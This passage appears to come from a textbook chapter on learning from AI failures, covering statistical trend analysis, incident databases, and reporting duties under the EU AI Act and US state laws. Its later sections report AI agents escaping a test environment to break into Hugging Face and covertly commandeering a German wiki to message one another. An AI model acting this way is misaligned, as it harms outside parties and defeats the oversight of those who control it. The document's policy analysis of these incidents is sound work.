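Fewer failures after a repair may only mean that people used the system less, or that chance favoured it. Pan and colleagues show how to allow for both in their analysis of the 479 disengagements by self-driving cars. They fitted each company's monthly counts with a Poisson model, which is a standard way to describe counts of independent events:

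*N*ₘₜ ~ Poisson(*x*ₘₜ × exp(*α*ₘ + *β*ₘ*t*))

Here *N*ₘₜ is the number of disengagements by company *m* in month *t*, and *x*ₘₜ is the number of miles its cars drove. The exponential term is the expected number of disengagements per mile; *α* sets its level and *β* sets its trend. If a company doubles its mileage, the expected number of disengagements also doubles, so extra driving alone does not look like a decline in reliability.

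The expected rate changes by a factor of exp(*β*) each month, where *β* is the slope. Waymo's estimated slope was −0.021, a fall of about 2 per cent a month, or 38 per cent between the first month and the last. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimate, was 0.011. The slope was therefore about 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the evidence for an improvement was already weak.

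The Poisson model also assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. In a month with nine expected disengagements, the actual number would typically be within about three of that. Real counts often vary more, perhaps because a company changes its fleet or its routes. The researchers measured the extra variation with

*φ* = Σ [(count − expected)² / expected] / degrees of freedom

where the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of quantities fitted. If the assumption holds, *φ* is about 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the counts had about twice the expected variance. The correction multiplies the standard error by √*φ*, which raises it from 0.011 to about 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and chance could easily explain it.

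| Company | Slope | Change in rate per month | *φ* | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | −2.1% | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | −0.072 | −7.0% | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | −13.6% | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | +0.008 | +0.8% | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction. Waymo may have improved too, but its results are compatible with anything from a 5 per cent monthly fall to a 1 per cent rise. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for a company in Waymo's position is to keep monitoring and not report progress yet.

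Even Cruise's result does not show that a particular repair worked. Its rate could have fallen because of better software, easier routes or safety drivers who took over less readily. The correction makes the uncertainty more realistic but does not explain the extra variation. Combining all of a company's cars also hides differences between them. In 2022, Min and colleagues modelled the vehicles individually and reported improvement for some manufacturers.

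An engineer can study one repair by replacing the month number in the model with a variable that is 0 before the repair and 1 afterwards. Suppose the factory's assistant gives 8 outdated answers to 1,200 questions about changed steps in the year before a repair, and 3 to another 1,200 in the year after. The rate has fallen by 63 per cent, but if the repair had done nothing, chance alone would still produce a result at least this favourable about 11 per cent of the time, and extra variation would make it more likely. A small organisation will therefore usually learn more from repeating its tests than from waiting for field data.

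Teams also tend to make repairs after an unusually bad period, when the count would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing the new rate with a year of earlier data, rather than with the worst month, reduces this problem.

### Learning from other people's incidents

A team can learn of a failure from someone else's incident before its own system fails the same way, but incident databases need some interpretation. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes four recurring problems for editors.

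Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits. It is unclear when the faulty parts entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

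Repeated failures cause a similar difficulty, since a popular translation program can make the same mistake for thousands of people. The database's editors proposed recording such cases as *variants*, which have the same causes, type of harm and system as a known incident. A catalogue can likewise attach variants to an existing entry instead of adding a new one each time. Incident totals therefore also depend on how editors group the cases.

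Other harms are visible only across a whole population. YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. It is hard to identify a particular viewer who was harmed, though the effect on society could be serious. A catalogue that accepts only incidents with a named victim would omit this case.

Finally, important facts may be unavailable. News reports seldom describe a system's configuration, and even its operator may have lost the logs. One of the database's classification schemes therefore marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeps the supporting passage from the report. For another scheme, Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the people classifying incidents but did not remove it.

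The factory could mark its Amazon example this way, listing the outdated wiki as a known cause and a superseded document as only a potential one.

The next task is to find the incidents that are relevant to a particular system. Kornilova and colleagues describe a method from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. A language model reads each incident report and writes a statement of the system's purpose as it might have been written before deployment. It also condenses a company's description of its own system into a statement of purpose. Software then converts the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for incidents whose numbers are close to those of the company's system.

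This can connect systems that share no supplier or vocabulary. A company whose tool suggests code as programmers type can find an incident in which a different code-completion tool reproduced unlicensed code. The factory might also find the Amazon case, since both organisations used AI to give staff advice based on internal documents. An earlier approach relied on people to infer each system's purpose, which was slow and speculative.

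The automated version is faster but still speculative, because the language model may generate a purpose that the report does not support. Companies may also withhold details of their systems for commercial or security reasons, which leaves less information to match. Kornilova and colleagues report no test of how many relevant incidents the method finds or how many of its matches are useful.

Matching by purpose would also miss defects that come with a component, such as a backdoor, so a team should search by model and software version as well.

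### Who has to report a failure?

Most organisations may keep their AI failures to themselves. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Several American states have since passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The main American and European duties are:

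| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
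| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Article 73 allows a provider to submit an incomplete report and complete it later, which helps when the cause is still uncertain.

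It is less clear who has to comply with Article 73 now. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a set of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed most duties for high-risk systems. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

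The amendments do not postpone Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* therefore lists it as applying to high-risk systems in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. It is hard to see how Article 73 can apply to those systems when the rules that make them high-risk do not yet apply. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Perhaps few providers have a clear duty under Article 73 today, but a company whose product will obviously be high-risk has good reason to prepare.

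The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives definitions and practical examples but predates the amendments, so a provider should check for later guidance. It should also confirm where to send its report. Article 73 normally requires a report to a national authority, but if the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the report now generally goes to the EU's AI Office.

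### What the duties leave out

The American laws cover a narrow range of failures. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

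That definition may not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw and harmed a company that had no part in the test, but they may have deceived no one while using every available means to complete their task. The break-in caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer would often need a full investigation to establish deception or catastrophic risk, although reports are meant to bring such information to light.

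European law seems to have covered the same event. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that Article 55 applies once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

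Strange behaviour without clear harm may have no definite reporting deadline. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, making about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when.

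Outside researchers discovered the agents on the wiki. A developer with a legal duty to report failures can't report one it hasn't noticed, and the organisation using the system is often better placed to notice it. The EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious risks, but that duty has been postponed until at least December 2027.

Many ordinary failures fall outside all of these rules. The account takeovers missed by the bank in the earlier example cost £50,000 a day, but its fraud detector is not a frontier model, and the EU's list of high-risk uses makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The factory's wrong repairs would probably not qualify either, unless somebody got badly hurt. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a patient's death would have to be reported under the separate rules on devices.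 Near misses and failures that do a little harm to many people are also easy to leave out, although they are some of the most useful evidence for a catalogue.

### How much should organisations publish?

Publication helps outsiders find causes the developer missed. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, used the public facts to identify open questions, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena recommend sharing reports with the public where appropriate, and with governments that have the expertise to act on them. They point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and that some restrict what agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI.

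Companies may resist reporting incidents because a detailed report can expose trade secrets and because volunteering information may draw more criticism than staying silent. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it won't protect the company's reputation. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would make reporting easier, but a combined report might omit the configuration and sequence of events that an engineer needs to recognise the failure elsewhere.

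An organisation can usually publish the general part of a catalogue entry and keep the local part private. If the entry describes an attack, the organisation should also withhold any working example until affected users have had time to install a fix, because attackers often act within days of a public demonstration.

Accidents are usually safer to publish, but describing an accidental weakness can still help an attacker. If the bank announced that its detector overlooked payments to phone numbers, thieves would start using those payments. The bank would do better to warn the supplier and the other banks that use the detector, then publish the entry once they had closed the gap.
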